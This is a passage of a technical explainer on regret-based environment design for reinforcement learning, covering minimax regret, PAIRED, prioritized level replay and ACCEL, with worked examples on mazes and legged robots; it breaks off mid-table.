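# Regret-Based Environment Design for Training Robust and Cautious Robot Policies

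## What is regret-based environment design, and why would a robot need it?

Regret-based environment design is a family of methods for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The methods choose which simulated environments the program trains in, favoring those where it currently does much worse than it could. They aim to produce a controller that keeps working in situations its designers did not anticipate. For a robot, failing in such a situation can mean falling down the stairs or hitting somebody.

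### Learning to act in a simulator

A robot of this kind runs a policy, a function that takes in sensor readings and outputs the next action. The function is usually a neural network. After each action the simulator gives a reward, a number defined by the designer, such as a positive number for progress towards a goal and a negative one for a fall. The return is the sum of these rewards over one attempt, or episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching the goal later lowers the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. Many algorithms also fit a value estimate, a prediction of the return still to come from the present situation,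 and compare it with the outcome to identify which actions turned out better than usual.

Early in training, a legged robot mostly falls over. Falls are harmless in a simulator, but practice on the real machine brings extra costs and safety risks. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives this as the reason robots are commonly trained in simulation and deployed afterwards. But somebody has to decide what the simulator contains. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can lie in any arrangement, including on top of one another, and the developer may not know which arrangements are typical or which cause trouble. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, likewise point out that nobody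 can list every situation that might be hazardous in a realistic application.

A policy that performs well on average can still knock a lower leg against an obstacle or lose its balance under difficult conditions. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), by Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged robots, starts from this observation. Ordinary training does little to correct such failures because they are rare. If a policy falls on one staircase in a hundred, it encounters that staircase in only one training episode in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine dominate what it learns.

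### Levels and the level space

In this field, a level is one fully specified training environment, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal, or a piece of ground for a walking robot. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes terrain for four-legged robots with eight numbers between 0 and 1. These control a slope of up to about 20 degrees, the height and width of stairs, the size and spacing of smooth bumps, the width of trenches (at most 6 cm, scaled to the robot) and the height and width of scattered blocks. The eight values and a random seed, which settles the remaining detail, define a level. The level space is everything that the eight numbers can describe. With only ten possible values for each number, it would contain a hundred million combinations.

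The walking policies in that benchmark are blind, so they cannot see the terrain. Only the value estimate, which the robot does not need after training, receives a small grid of ground heights. This blindness is an extreme case of partial observability, in which sensors reveal only part of the state of the world. Murphy's example is a maze where the same image of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different action.

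The standard mathematical description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions, the observations, the reward, the discount factor, a rule for how the state changes after an action, and a rule for what the sensors report in each state. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of parameters whose values the designer leaves open, and call the result an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. Fixing a value θ from Θ turns the UPOMDP into an ordinary POMDP, or level. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares the UPOMDP to a level editor. In the maze example from *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), θ determines the goal and the obstacles, while the rules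 of movement and the reward stay the same in every level.

The original definition lets the parameters θ change at every time step, so θ can also be a sequence of shoves against the robot's body. In the standard version, the policy does not receive θ as an input, so it has to infer what sort of level it is in from its observations, if they contain enough information.

Unsupervised environment design is the problem of producing, for a given UPOMDP and policy, a distribution of levels suited to training that policy further. The designer supplies the level space but no list of important cases. A generator, which may be a trained network or just a random sampler, proposes levels, and the learner trains on them. The generator then proposes more levels, taking the improved learner into account. The curriculum is the changing distribution of levels that this loop produces.

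### Regret

What should the generator look for? Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. The regret of π on that level is

Regret(π, θ) = max U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. In words, it is the best return that any policy could obtain on the level, minus the return that the learner does obtain. Regret is never negative. It is zero wherever the learner already does as well as possible, however good or bad "as well as possible" may be on that level. The policy that supplies the maximum may differ from one level to the next, so the learner, which has to cope with all levels, faces comparison with a specialist on each.

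Minimax regret extends the idea of regret on a single level to a rule for choosing between policies. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. It comes from decision theory, where people use it when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Jiang illustrates it with an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The order corresponds to the policy and the weather to the level.

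| Order | Profit if cold | Profit if warm | Profit if hot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 200 |

On a hot day the large order earns 750 dollars and the small one 150, so the regret in the top row is 600. Minimax regret picks the large order. The maximin rule, which picks the order with the highest minimum profit, chooses the medium one. Maximising the average profit, with the three kinds of weather treated as equally likely, also gives the medium order. Only the large order can earn as little as 100 dollars, so the choice that minimises the largest regret is not always the safe one.

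Dennis and colleagues match each of these rules to a way of generating levels. Treating all outcomes as equally likely corresponds to domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Maximin corresponds to a failure-maximising generator, which seeks the levels where the learner's return is lowest, and minimax regret corresponds to one that seeks the levels where regret is highest.

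### Three corridors

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the far end of a corridor, and the level space contains only three corridors. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Level | Learner's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Narrow passage with a pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Corridor where a crash is unavoidable | −1 | −1 | 0 |

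Domain randomisation picks all three levels equally often. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes this as the special case of environment design in which the generator's objective is constant, so every level scores the same. A third of the practice goes to the clear corridor, where only 0.1 is left to gain, and another third goes to a crash that no policy can prevent. With three levels this only wastes practice, but in a large level space the instructive levels may rarely appear, because they often need several features to coincide. If a hazard appears only when three independent parameters are all in the top tenth of their ranges, uniform sampling produces it once in a thousand levels on average. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give a maze example in which a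 randomly placed key and locked door make the maze harder only if the door blocks the way to the goal. Otherwise the learner can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall.

A failure-maximising generator chooses levels only for the learner's low return, so it picks the corridor with the unavoidable crash. It keeps picking that corridor because training cannot raise the return there above −1. In a maze, the same incentive leads a generator to wall off the goal. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises both random and failure-maximising generation for often producing levels that are trivial or effectively unsolvable.

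The regret-maximising generator picks the narrow passage, where the learner earns 0.6 less than it could. Its choice changes as the learner improves. Once the learner earns 0.75 in the passage, regret there falls to 0.05, so the generator switches to the clear corridor, where regret is 0.1. Over millions of levels, these changes produce a curriculum without anyone having ranked the levels by difficulty.

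Calculating regret requires the best possible return on each level, which would take an optimal policy for every level. Mead and colleagues note that this makes true regret intractable to compute in many complex tasks. Practical methods therefore rank levels by a score, a computable substitute for regret. PAIRED gets its score by training a second policy and comparing it with the learner's. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL score levels from the learner's own episodes, then replay the high-scoring levels or edit them into new ones.

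The methods began in mazes and games. Jiang takes the word "level" from research on game AI. PAIRED started mainly with grid mazes, and its successors added procedurally generated video games, car racing and a two-dimensional walker. Gilewicz and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that researchers still compared the methods mostly on problems like these.

### Robustness, zero-shot transfer and caution

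Environment design is meant to produce policies that are robust and that generalise. Neither term means that a policy is careful, though someone with a robot in mind may read them that way.

Robustness means few bad results across levels. One way to measure it is the mean success rate on the worst 25% of levels, which Gilewicz and colleagues report. This is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst stated share of cases. Using the same episodes to pick the worst levels and to score them can make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on every level, and each level is tested with four episodes. By chance, some levels will show one success or none, and the worst quarter will appear to have a success rate of 0.19. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore rank the levels on one set of episodes and score them on another.

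Zero-shot transfer means success on unseen levels without more training. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a strict definition, under which the policy can't be trained in the test environments or given any data from them. The test levels can come from the same distribution as the training levels or from a different one. Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot is one instance of the problem, provided that no real-world data went into the training. A policy can transfer well by this standard, succeeding on most unseen levels, and still lack robustness because it does terribly on a handful of them.

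A cautious policy gives up some speed or task reward to lower the chance or severity of harm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. The road is more slippery and looks unfamiliar, so the sensible response is to slow down. In their simplest test, a program is shown a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. It can also choose an eleventh action that always gives 0.25. When shown a picture of a boot instead, a cautious program chooses the 0.25. They also warn against equating caution with robustness to uncertainty, because planning for unfavourable cases produces caution only if the program has the right kind of uncertainty. A program that is confident the boot is a particular digit has no reason to choose the 0.25.

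In the narrow passage, a policy can easily have some of these properties without the others. One policy might squeeze past the pedestrian at full speed and reach the goal in every corridor of every building, seen or unseen. It would count as robust and transferable even if it often brushed against people. Another might never leave its charging station. It would hit nobody but fail every delivery, and its regret would be high wherever a delivery was possible. Regret compares returns, so it reflects contact with the pedestrian only if the reward function penalizes it. For this reason, some robotics groups also keep a safety cost, a separate tally of unwanted events. Ovinnikov and colleagues add up excessive tilt of the torso, legs folding too close to the body, and contacts of the thigh or shank. They use predictions of that tally to decide where the robot should practise, and they don't change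 the task reward, which already contains penalties for falls and collisions.

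## How does PAIRED generate hard but solvable environments?

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, trains a second policy alongside the learner and uses the second policy's return in place of the unknown best return. The generator is rewarded when the second policy does well on a level and the learner does badly. It receives no reward if neither policy can solve the level. This trains the generator to build levels that the second policy can solve but the learner can't. Dennis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and justified it with decision theory.

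### Decision rules as level generators

Decision theorists call a choice without known probabilities a decision under ignorance, and the three rules from the ice cream example are classic ways to make one. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all outcomes as equally likely, underlies domain randomisation. Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from 1950, underlies failure-maximising generation. PAIRED approximates Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied which general conditions, or axioms, each of these rules satisfies.

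The correspondence between decision rules and generators extends beyond these three. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best return on any level. For finite problems, Dennis and colleagues prove that any ranking of policies that respects total domination and ties policies with the same fixed outcome is equivalent to ranking them by average return over some distribution of levels, which may differ from policy to policy. For minimax regret, this distribution mixes a baseline with the level where the policy's regret is largest. Choosing how to generate levels is therefore the same problem as choosing a decision rule.

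Under minimax regret, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two existing ones, which bears on PAIRED. In the lecture slides *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, Gray finds that the rule therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Jiang's ice cream example, the vendor's largest regret is 200 dollars for the large order and 250 for the medium order, so minimax regret favors the large one. Suppose the vendor could also stock hot chocolate, which would earn 400 dollars on a cold day and nothing otherwise. The best possible profit on a cold day would rise from 250 to 400 dollars, raising the large order's largest regret to 300. The medium order's would stay at 250, so minimax regret would now favor it. The hot chocolate would not be chosen, because its own largest regret is 750.

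When the options are robot policies, one that excels on a single level and fails everywhere else can change which policy has minimax regret, because it raises the return that regret is measured against on that level. PAIRED measures regret against a second policy, so that policy's abilities affect what the learner learns.

### A guarantee of success, and its condition

The main argument for minimax regret is Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper. Suppose that every return counts either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max, and that every success is worth more than every failure. Suppose also that the gap between the two classes, C = S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread within either of them:

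max(S_max − S_min, F_max − F_min) < C.

If a single policy can succeed on every solvable level, then any policy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds on all of them.

A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret below C on all levels. On a solvable level, it falls short of the best return by at most the spread among successful returns, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level, every policy fails, so this policy's regret is at most the spread among failing returns, which is also less than C. A minimax regret policy has the lowest possible maximum regret, so its maximum regret must also be below C. But a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, because it earns at most F_max where another policy earns at least S_min. A minimax regret policy therefore succeeds on every solvable level.

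Neither of the other rules offers this guarantee, as Dennis and colleagues show with two small payoff tables in which returns from 75 to 100 are successes and returns from −1 to 0 are failures. In the first table, one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and another earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the policy that always fails, because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. In the second table, one policy earns 75 on all five levels. Each of the other five policies fails on a different level, earning 0 there and 100 on the other four. These five average 80, so averaging over equally likely levels selects one of them over the policy that always succeeds. Reweighting the levels doesn't help, since under any weighting at least one of the five averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the policy that always succeeds, because its regret is 25 on every level, while each of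 the others has a regret of 100 on the level where it fails.

A robot designer would usually make the same choice, preferring a walking policy that is a little slow on all staircases to one that is quick on four and falls on the fifth. But the guarantee depends on the reward function, and the maze reward in the 2020 experiments does not meet its condition. An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T, earns 1 − 0.9(M/T), and one that never reaches it earns 0. Rewards for success therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of nearly 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure.

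In practice, failing to meet this condition could lead minimax regret to prefer a policy that fails a solvable level. For example, the best possible return might be 0.3 in a long maze and nearly 1 in a short one. A policy that solves both but wanders through the short maze for a return of 0.5 has a maximum regret of about 0.5. A policy that is perfect on the short maze but fails the long one has a maximum regret of 0.3, so minimax regret prefers it. Ignoring discounting, changing the 0.9 in the reward to 0.4 would satisfy the condition by putting the return for every success between 0.6 and 1. The assumption that one policy can succeed on every solvable level is harder to satisfy, particularly when the robot cannot see what kind of level it is on.

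### The training loop

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once. The protagonist is the learner, the policy that the designer wants to keep. The antagonist is a second policy, and the generator builds levels for both policies.

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist attempts the level several times, and the antagonist attempts the same level several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The result is the estimate of regret.
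4. The generator receives the estimate as its reward, and an update makes it more likely to build levels that scored well.
5. Further updates improve the protagonist and the antagonist.

In symbols, the estimate is

Regret ≈ max U(τ_A) − mean U(τ_P),

where τ_A runs over the antagonist's episodes and τ_P over the protagonist's. Suppose the antagonist earns 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.8 in four attempts, and the protagonist 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. The estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Subtracting one average from the other would give only 0.275, even though the antagonist has demonstrated that 0.8 is within reach. Dennis and colleagues found that taking the maximum also made the generator's reward less noisy.

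The regret estimate is imperfect because the antagonist is still learning. Jiang notes that the difference between the two policies' expected returns is a lower bound on true regret, since no policy can beat the best one. A weak antagonist therefore makes the estimate too low. Using the antagonist's maximum return over episodes partly corrects this, but it can overestimate regret when outcomes depend partly on chance.

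The published algorithm gives the antagonist the regret as its reward and the protagonist the negative of the regret. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both policies the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, which led to more complex behaviour in the mazes. They suspected that regret is too noisy a training signal, because each policy's regret depends on the other's performance, which it can neither observe nor control. In the tests on unseen mazes, however, their best settings had both policies optimise regret.

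In the maze experiments, the generator works on a grid of 13 by 13 free tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, choosing one of the 169 tiles each time. It observes the whole grid as it builds and receives a random vector that lets it vary its designs. The protagonist and antagonist observe only a five-by-five patch of the maze and the direction they are facing.

An alternative generator went through the tiles in order, placing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. With this design, the longest routes that protagonists learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 with the standard design. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the start of training, when an untrained generator of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Both policies then fail, so the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no signal about what to build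 instead. Using an antagonist therefore steers the generator away from impossible mazes only if it first produces some solvable ones.

### Why the generator starts with easy levels

The generator earns the most from the easiest level that the protagonist cannot yet solve, rather than the hardest solvable one, because the reward includes a speed bonus. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns 0.93, and one that needs 150 steps earns 0.46. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the regret is 0.93 on the easy maze and 0.46 on the hard one.

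Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the regret there shrinks and the generator has to find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a child can nearly do alone. This progression from easy to hard depends on the reward. If every success earned exactly 1, the easy and the hard maze would produce the same regret, and nothing would make the generator begin with the easy one.

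### What holds at equilibrium

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the protagonist in this loop is a minimax regret policy. The first is that the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The second is that the antagonist and generator could not do better against the protagonist even by changing both their strategies at once. The proof treats the antagonist and generator as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss. The minimax theorem applies to two-player games of this kind, so the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises the largest regret.

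Without the condition on joint changes, a three-player equilibrium can be useless. Suppose there are two levels, a corridor and a maze. Both policies can solve only the corridor, and the generator proposes only the corridor. The generator would gain nothing by switching to the maze, since the antagonist fails there too, and the antagonist would gain nothing by learning a maze that never comes up. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium with zero estimated regret, even though the protagonist cannot solve a solvable maze. Jiang mentions such equilibria and reports that random starting weights and noise in the design process seem to prevent them in practice.

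Without coordination, PAIRED still has a weaker guarantee that, at any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always have copied the antagonist, so its estimated regret cannot be positive on the level the generator chose. The generator would have chosen any level with higher regret, so the estimate is not positive on any other level either. This does not ensure that the protagonist does well when the antagonist does poorly. In the corridor example, the guarantee holds even though both fail the maze.

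*SPADE* (2026) applies the idea to a reasoning agent and a designer of executable environments, and reaches a stronger result under stronger assumptions. It proves that if one policy is optimal in every environment, the agent has zero regret in every environment at every pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomised strategies).

These results all describe equilibria, but training may never reach one. Suppose one player adjusts x to make the product xy small while the other adjusts y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the second player raises y, the first lowers x below zero, the second then lowers y, and they circle the equilibrium. If both move simultaneously in steps of a fixed size, they drift away from it. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) prove that learners which follow their own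 gradients can also settle at points that are not equilibria, and can almost surely avoid some equilibria.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PAIRED is unlikely to converge to a Nash equilibrium. The 2020 analysis assumes a finite table of payoffs for deterministic policies, but the actual method adjusts the weights of neural networks whose actions are partly random. As a function of those weights, the objective is neither convex for the learner nor concave for the generator, and the minimax theorem requires both. Theorem 2 therefore explains what the method aims for, but whether a trained policy is any good has to be tested by experiment.

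### The experiments of 2020

Dennis and colleagues trained policies with PAIRED, with domain randomisation, and with a failure-maximising generator made by removing the antagonist. They tested the policies on mazes designed by hand. Five separately trained policies for each method made ten attempts at each test maze. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for failure-maximising training and 0% for domain randomisation. On another, called Maze, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 18% of attempts and those from the other two methods in 0%. All three methods did well on easier tests, such as mazes with only a few scattered blocks.

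PAIRED's mazes began with short routes and few blocks and became more intricate during training, which fits these results. Still, the 18% success rate comes from nine successes in 50 attempts, across only five training runs. Dennis and colleagues also selected settings using a different maze and a different labyrinth, so the test levels were new to the policies but not of an entirely new kind.

Two variations tested the role of the antagonist. In one, whichever of the two policies was currently doing better served as the antagonist. In the other, a population of policies competed, and regret was estimated as the best member's return minus the average return. Both variations produced policies that could solve some of the hard mazes, but they did worse than the original. Theorem 2 requires the generator to cooperate with a fixed antagonist, which both variations prevent, so the result is at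 least consistent with the theory.

The experiment closest to robotics used the hopper, a one-legged machine in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A level was a sequence of extra torques on the hopper's joints, one set per time step, which the generator chose without seeing what the hopper was doing. Over the first 300 rounds of training, the limit on these torques rose from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to its full strength. After that, the failure-maximising generator could make hopping impossible, and it kept the learner's reward at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible because torques that also made the antagonist fail would have given it no reward. In later tests with altered mass and friction, PAIRED's policy performed better than the failure-maximising one. The comparison did not include domain randomisation, the usual method for varying mass and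 friction.

These experiments established the idea, but their numbers are now history. By 2023, methods without a learned generator had clearly overtaken PAIRED on mazes.

### Why PAIRED is hard to train

Mediratta and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, attribute the problem mostly to the generator. It must make a long series of decisions, which in the maze means repeatedly choosing among 169 tiles, before it receives a single reward for the finished level. It then has to work out which placements contributed to that reward. Meanwhile, both policies keep changing, so a level that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn nothing now.

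One consequence is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the available actions. When its entropy collapses, the generator stops exploring and builds much the same level every time. PAIRED's mazes became sparser as training continued, and many were practically empty, so the learner got little practice at navigating around walls.

The protagonist can also fall permanently behind the antagonist. On racing tracks, the generator settled on simple round circuits that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, even after five million steps. Regret on those circuits was real and stayed high, so the generator kept producing them. Regret measures how much better a learner could do, which can differ from how much it is about to learn.

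Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards all the networks for keeping their choices varied. The other was behavioural cloning, in which one policy imitates another. At regular intervals they added a penalty to the protagonist's training objective,

L = L_PPO + E[D_KL(π_A ‖ π_P)],

where L_PPO is the ordinary loss of proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The added term measures how far the protagonist's action probabilities are from the antagonist's in the situations that the protagonist encounters. Since the antagonist can already solve the levels that PAIRED selects, it serves as a demonstrator. In the two-way version, the antagonist imitates the protagonist as well.

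The table gives average results on unseen levels. The racing figures are returns on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The maze figures are success rates on 12 test mazes. Each training maze could contain wall blocks up to a limit, which was either 25 or a number drawn at random between 0 and 60.

| Method | Racing | Mazes, budget of 25 | Mazes, budget of 0–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
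| With entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| With entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Best method without a learned generator | 531 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

(The last row is a variant of prioritized level replay for racing and the 25-block budget, and ACCEL for the 0–60 budget.)

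The entropy bonus helps everywhere, and on its own it closes most of the gap in racing and in the mazes with the 0–60 budget. Cloning is much less dependable. The two-way version is best on the racing tracks and the one-way version is best with the 25-block budget, but with the 0–60 budget the entropy bonus does better without cloning. Without the bonus, cloning lowers the success rate under the 25-block budget to 0.18. This may be partly because imitation makes the two policies more alike, and PAIRED relies on the difference between them to find regret.

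Part of the entropy repair restores an older setting, since Dennis and colleagues had already used an entropy coefficient of 0.1 for PAIRED's generator in their tests on unseen mazes. Mediratta and colleagues' baseline version had a coefficient of zero, so the rows for plain PAIRED probably understate what the original method could do with tuning. Training time also differed. Jiang gives three billion steps for the original maze results, while the PAIRED runs in the 0–60 column had 250 million and ACCEL's had 400 million. The tuned versions also had a small advantage, because three of the twelve test mazes and three of the twenty tracks were used to select their settings.

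A further experiment replaced the learned generator with random edits to earlier levels and kept the antagonist for estimating regret. On its own, this version scored 0.50 on the test mazes with the 0–60 budget. With one-way cloning it scored 0.79 over ten training runs, slightly ahead of ACCEL at 0.75. The strongest version of PAIRED on these mazes therefore had no learned generator. ACCEL had earlier averaged 0.61 over five runs, and its rise to 0.75 is larger than many of the differences between methods in the table.

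Monette and colleagues use a much simpler learned generator, which assigns a probability to each level in a list and adjusts the probabilities to favour levels with high scores. An entropy term stops all the probability from going to one level and ensures that the generator has a single best distribution for any given policy. If the generator also learns much faster than the policy, the method provably converges to a point where neither can gain by small changes, which is a weaker property than minimax regret over the whole level space. The method beat earlier ones in two of three test domains, but the versions tested relaxed some of the theory's assumptions because those assumptions hurt performance.

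Recent work often doesn't use an adversary network. *DiscoGen* (2026), a collection of tasks for automated algorithm discovery, describes environment design as a game between an adversary and a student, but its starting code samples a large batch of random levels, scores each from the student's own attempts, and trains the student on a mix of the high-scoring levels and new random ones.

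## How do prioritized level replay and ACCEL find useful levels?

Prioritized level replay, or PLR, draws levels at random, scores each one from the learner's attempt at it, and replays the high-scoring levels for more practice. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to levels it has replayed, so that hard levels can develop from easy ones. Neither method needs PAIRED's antagonist. The simulator only has to recreate a level on request, usually from a stored random seed or the level's parameters.

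### The replay loop

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the method for games whose levels come from random seeds. When the supply of levels is unlimited, the program keeps a buffer, a list of limited length that holds levels and their scores, and repeats these steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
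2. It samples a new level from the level space, or draws one from the buffer.
3. The learner plays the level, and the training algorithm updates the learner from that episode.
4. The program computes a score from the episode and records when the episode took place.
5. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the new level displaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability, provided that the new level has the higher score.

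In this first version, the score was the average absolute error of the learner's value estimate. The errors are small on levels far beyond the learner's abilities, where the estimate soon predicts failure, and on levels the learner has mastered, where it correctly predicts success. They are largest on levels the learner solves only some of the time, and Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected practice on those levels to help most.

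"Prioritized Level Replay" tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated video games, with 200 training levels for each game. The average return on unseen levels was 28% higher with replay than with uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In a grid world where the learner has to find keys and open doors, replay on 6,000 levels gave better test results than uniform sampling from all of the roughly four billion levels. The program had no information about difficulty, yet its replay probabilities moved from easy levels to hard ones during training, though on this grid world the shift began only after about 4,000 updates.

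### Rank and staleness

The probability of replaying level i combines two shares:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

P_S is the share based on scores, where the highest-scoring level has rank 1. P_C is the share based on staleness, the number of episodes since the program last used the level. The current episode number is c, and C_i is the number of the episode that last used level i. The coefficient ρ balances the two shares. The temperature β controls how strongly the score-based share favours the top ranks.

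With four levels and a temperature of 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. They add up to 25/12, so the score-based shares are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. If the lowest-ranked level was last played 14 episodes ago, the others were played recently, and ρ = 0.3, the probabilities are as follows.

| Rank | Score-based share | Episodes since last use | Staleness share | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
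| 1 | 48% | 1 | 5% | 35.1% |
| 2 | 24% | 2 | 10% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 16% | 3 | 15% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 12% | 14 | 70% | 29.4% |

The neglected level is now the second most likely choice. Replaying it is useful because its score reflects how the learner did the last time it played the level. A level that was too hard a thousand episodes ago may now be the right difficulty, but its score won't change until the learner plays it again. On Procgen, choosing by score alone or by staleness alone did considerably worse than uniform sampling, and only a mixture of the two did better.

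Researchers have often used a temperature much lower than 1. At β = 0.3, the four score-based shares become about 88%, 9%, 2% and 1%. At β = 0.1, the setting for Procgen, the top level gets 99.9%, so the agent replays other levels mostly because of their staleness. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* still combine scores and staleness in this way.

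### Two scores from one episode

The absolute error treats a return above the prediction in the same way as a return below it, and it does not generally correspond to regret. In 2021, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, proposed two replacements that come closer. Both use V(s_t), the value estimate for the situation s_t at step t. The first also uses the temporal-difference error,

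δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is the reward at step t plus the discounted next prediction, minus the present prediction. It is positive when a step turns out better than the estimate implied.

Positive value loss adds up these errors from each step to the end of the episode, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages over the T steps:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 ).

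The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of errors further in the future. With λ = 1, the inner sum is the return the learner obtained from step t onward minus the return it had predicted at that step.

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return that the learner has ever obtained on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) ).

Where rewards arrive throughout an episode, Jiang and colleagues use only the first prediction, V(s_0), because later ones leave out the reward already collected.

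In an invented example, an episode lasts three steps and gives a reward only at the end, with γ and λ set to 1. The learner predicts returns of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 at the three steps. Its best earlier return on this level was 1.0.

| Step | Prediction | Return minus prediction if it earns 0.8 | Return minus prediction if it earns 0 | Best return minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
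| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the learner earns 0.8, positive value loss is (0.4 + 0 + 0.3)/3 = 0.23. If it fails, positive value loss is zero, even though the learner once earned 1.0 on this level and now earns nothing. Maximum Monte Carlo is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4 in both cases, because it uses the learner's highest return on the level instead of its latest one. The original absolute error would be 0.27 if the learner earns 0.8 and 0.6 if it fails.

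Maximum Monte Carlo scores a level the learner has never solved no higher than an impossible one, because R_max is zero for both. Neither formula includes the best possible return, so whether the scores track regret has to be tested experimentally.

### Why training on less data can help

PLR as described so far trains the learner on every level it samples, including random levels that turn out to be useless. Jiang and colleagues introduced a variant, Robust PLR, that updates the policy only on replayed levels. The learner still plays each new random level, but only so that the program can score the level. If half of the episodes are replays, the other half are not used for training.

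The two sources of levels can be treated as two teachers. A curator picks the levels with the highest regret, and a random generator picks levels without regard to the learner. If p is the share of training that comes from the curator, the learner maximises p times its return on the curator's levels plus (1 − p) times its return on random ones. Good results on ordinary levels can therefore make up for poor results on rare ones.

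Jiang gives an example with two rare levels, A and B, and a great many ordinary ones. Here p is set to 1/2. The learner can choose one of four policies or pick among them at random before each episode.

| Policy | Level A | Level B | Each ordinary level |
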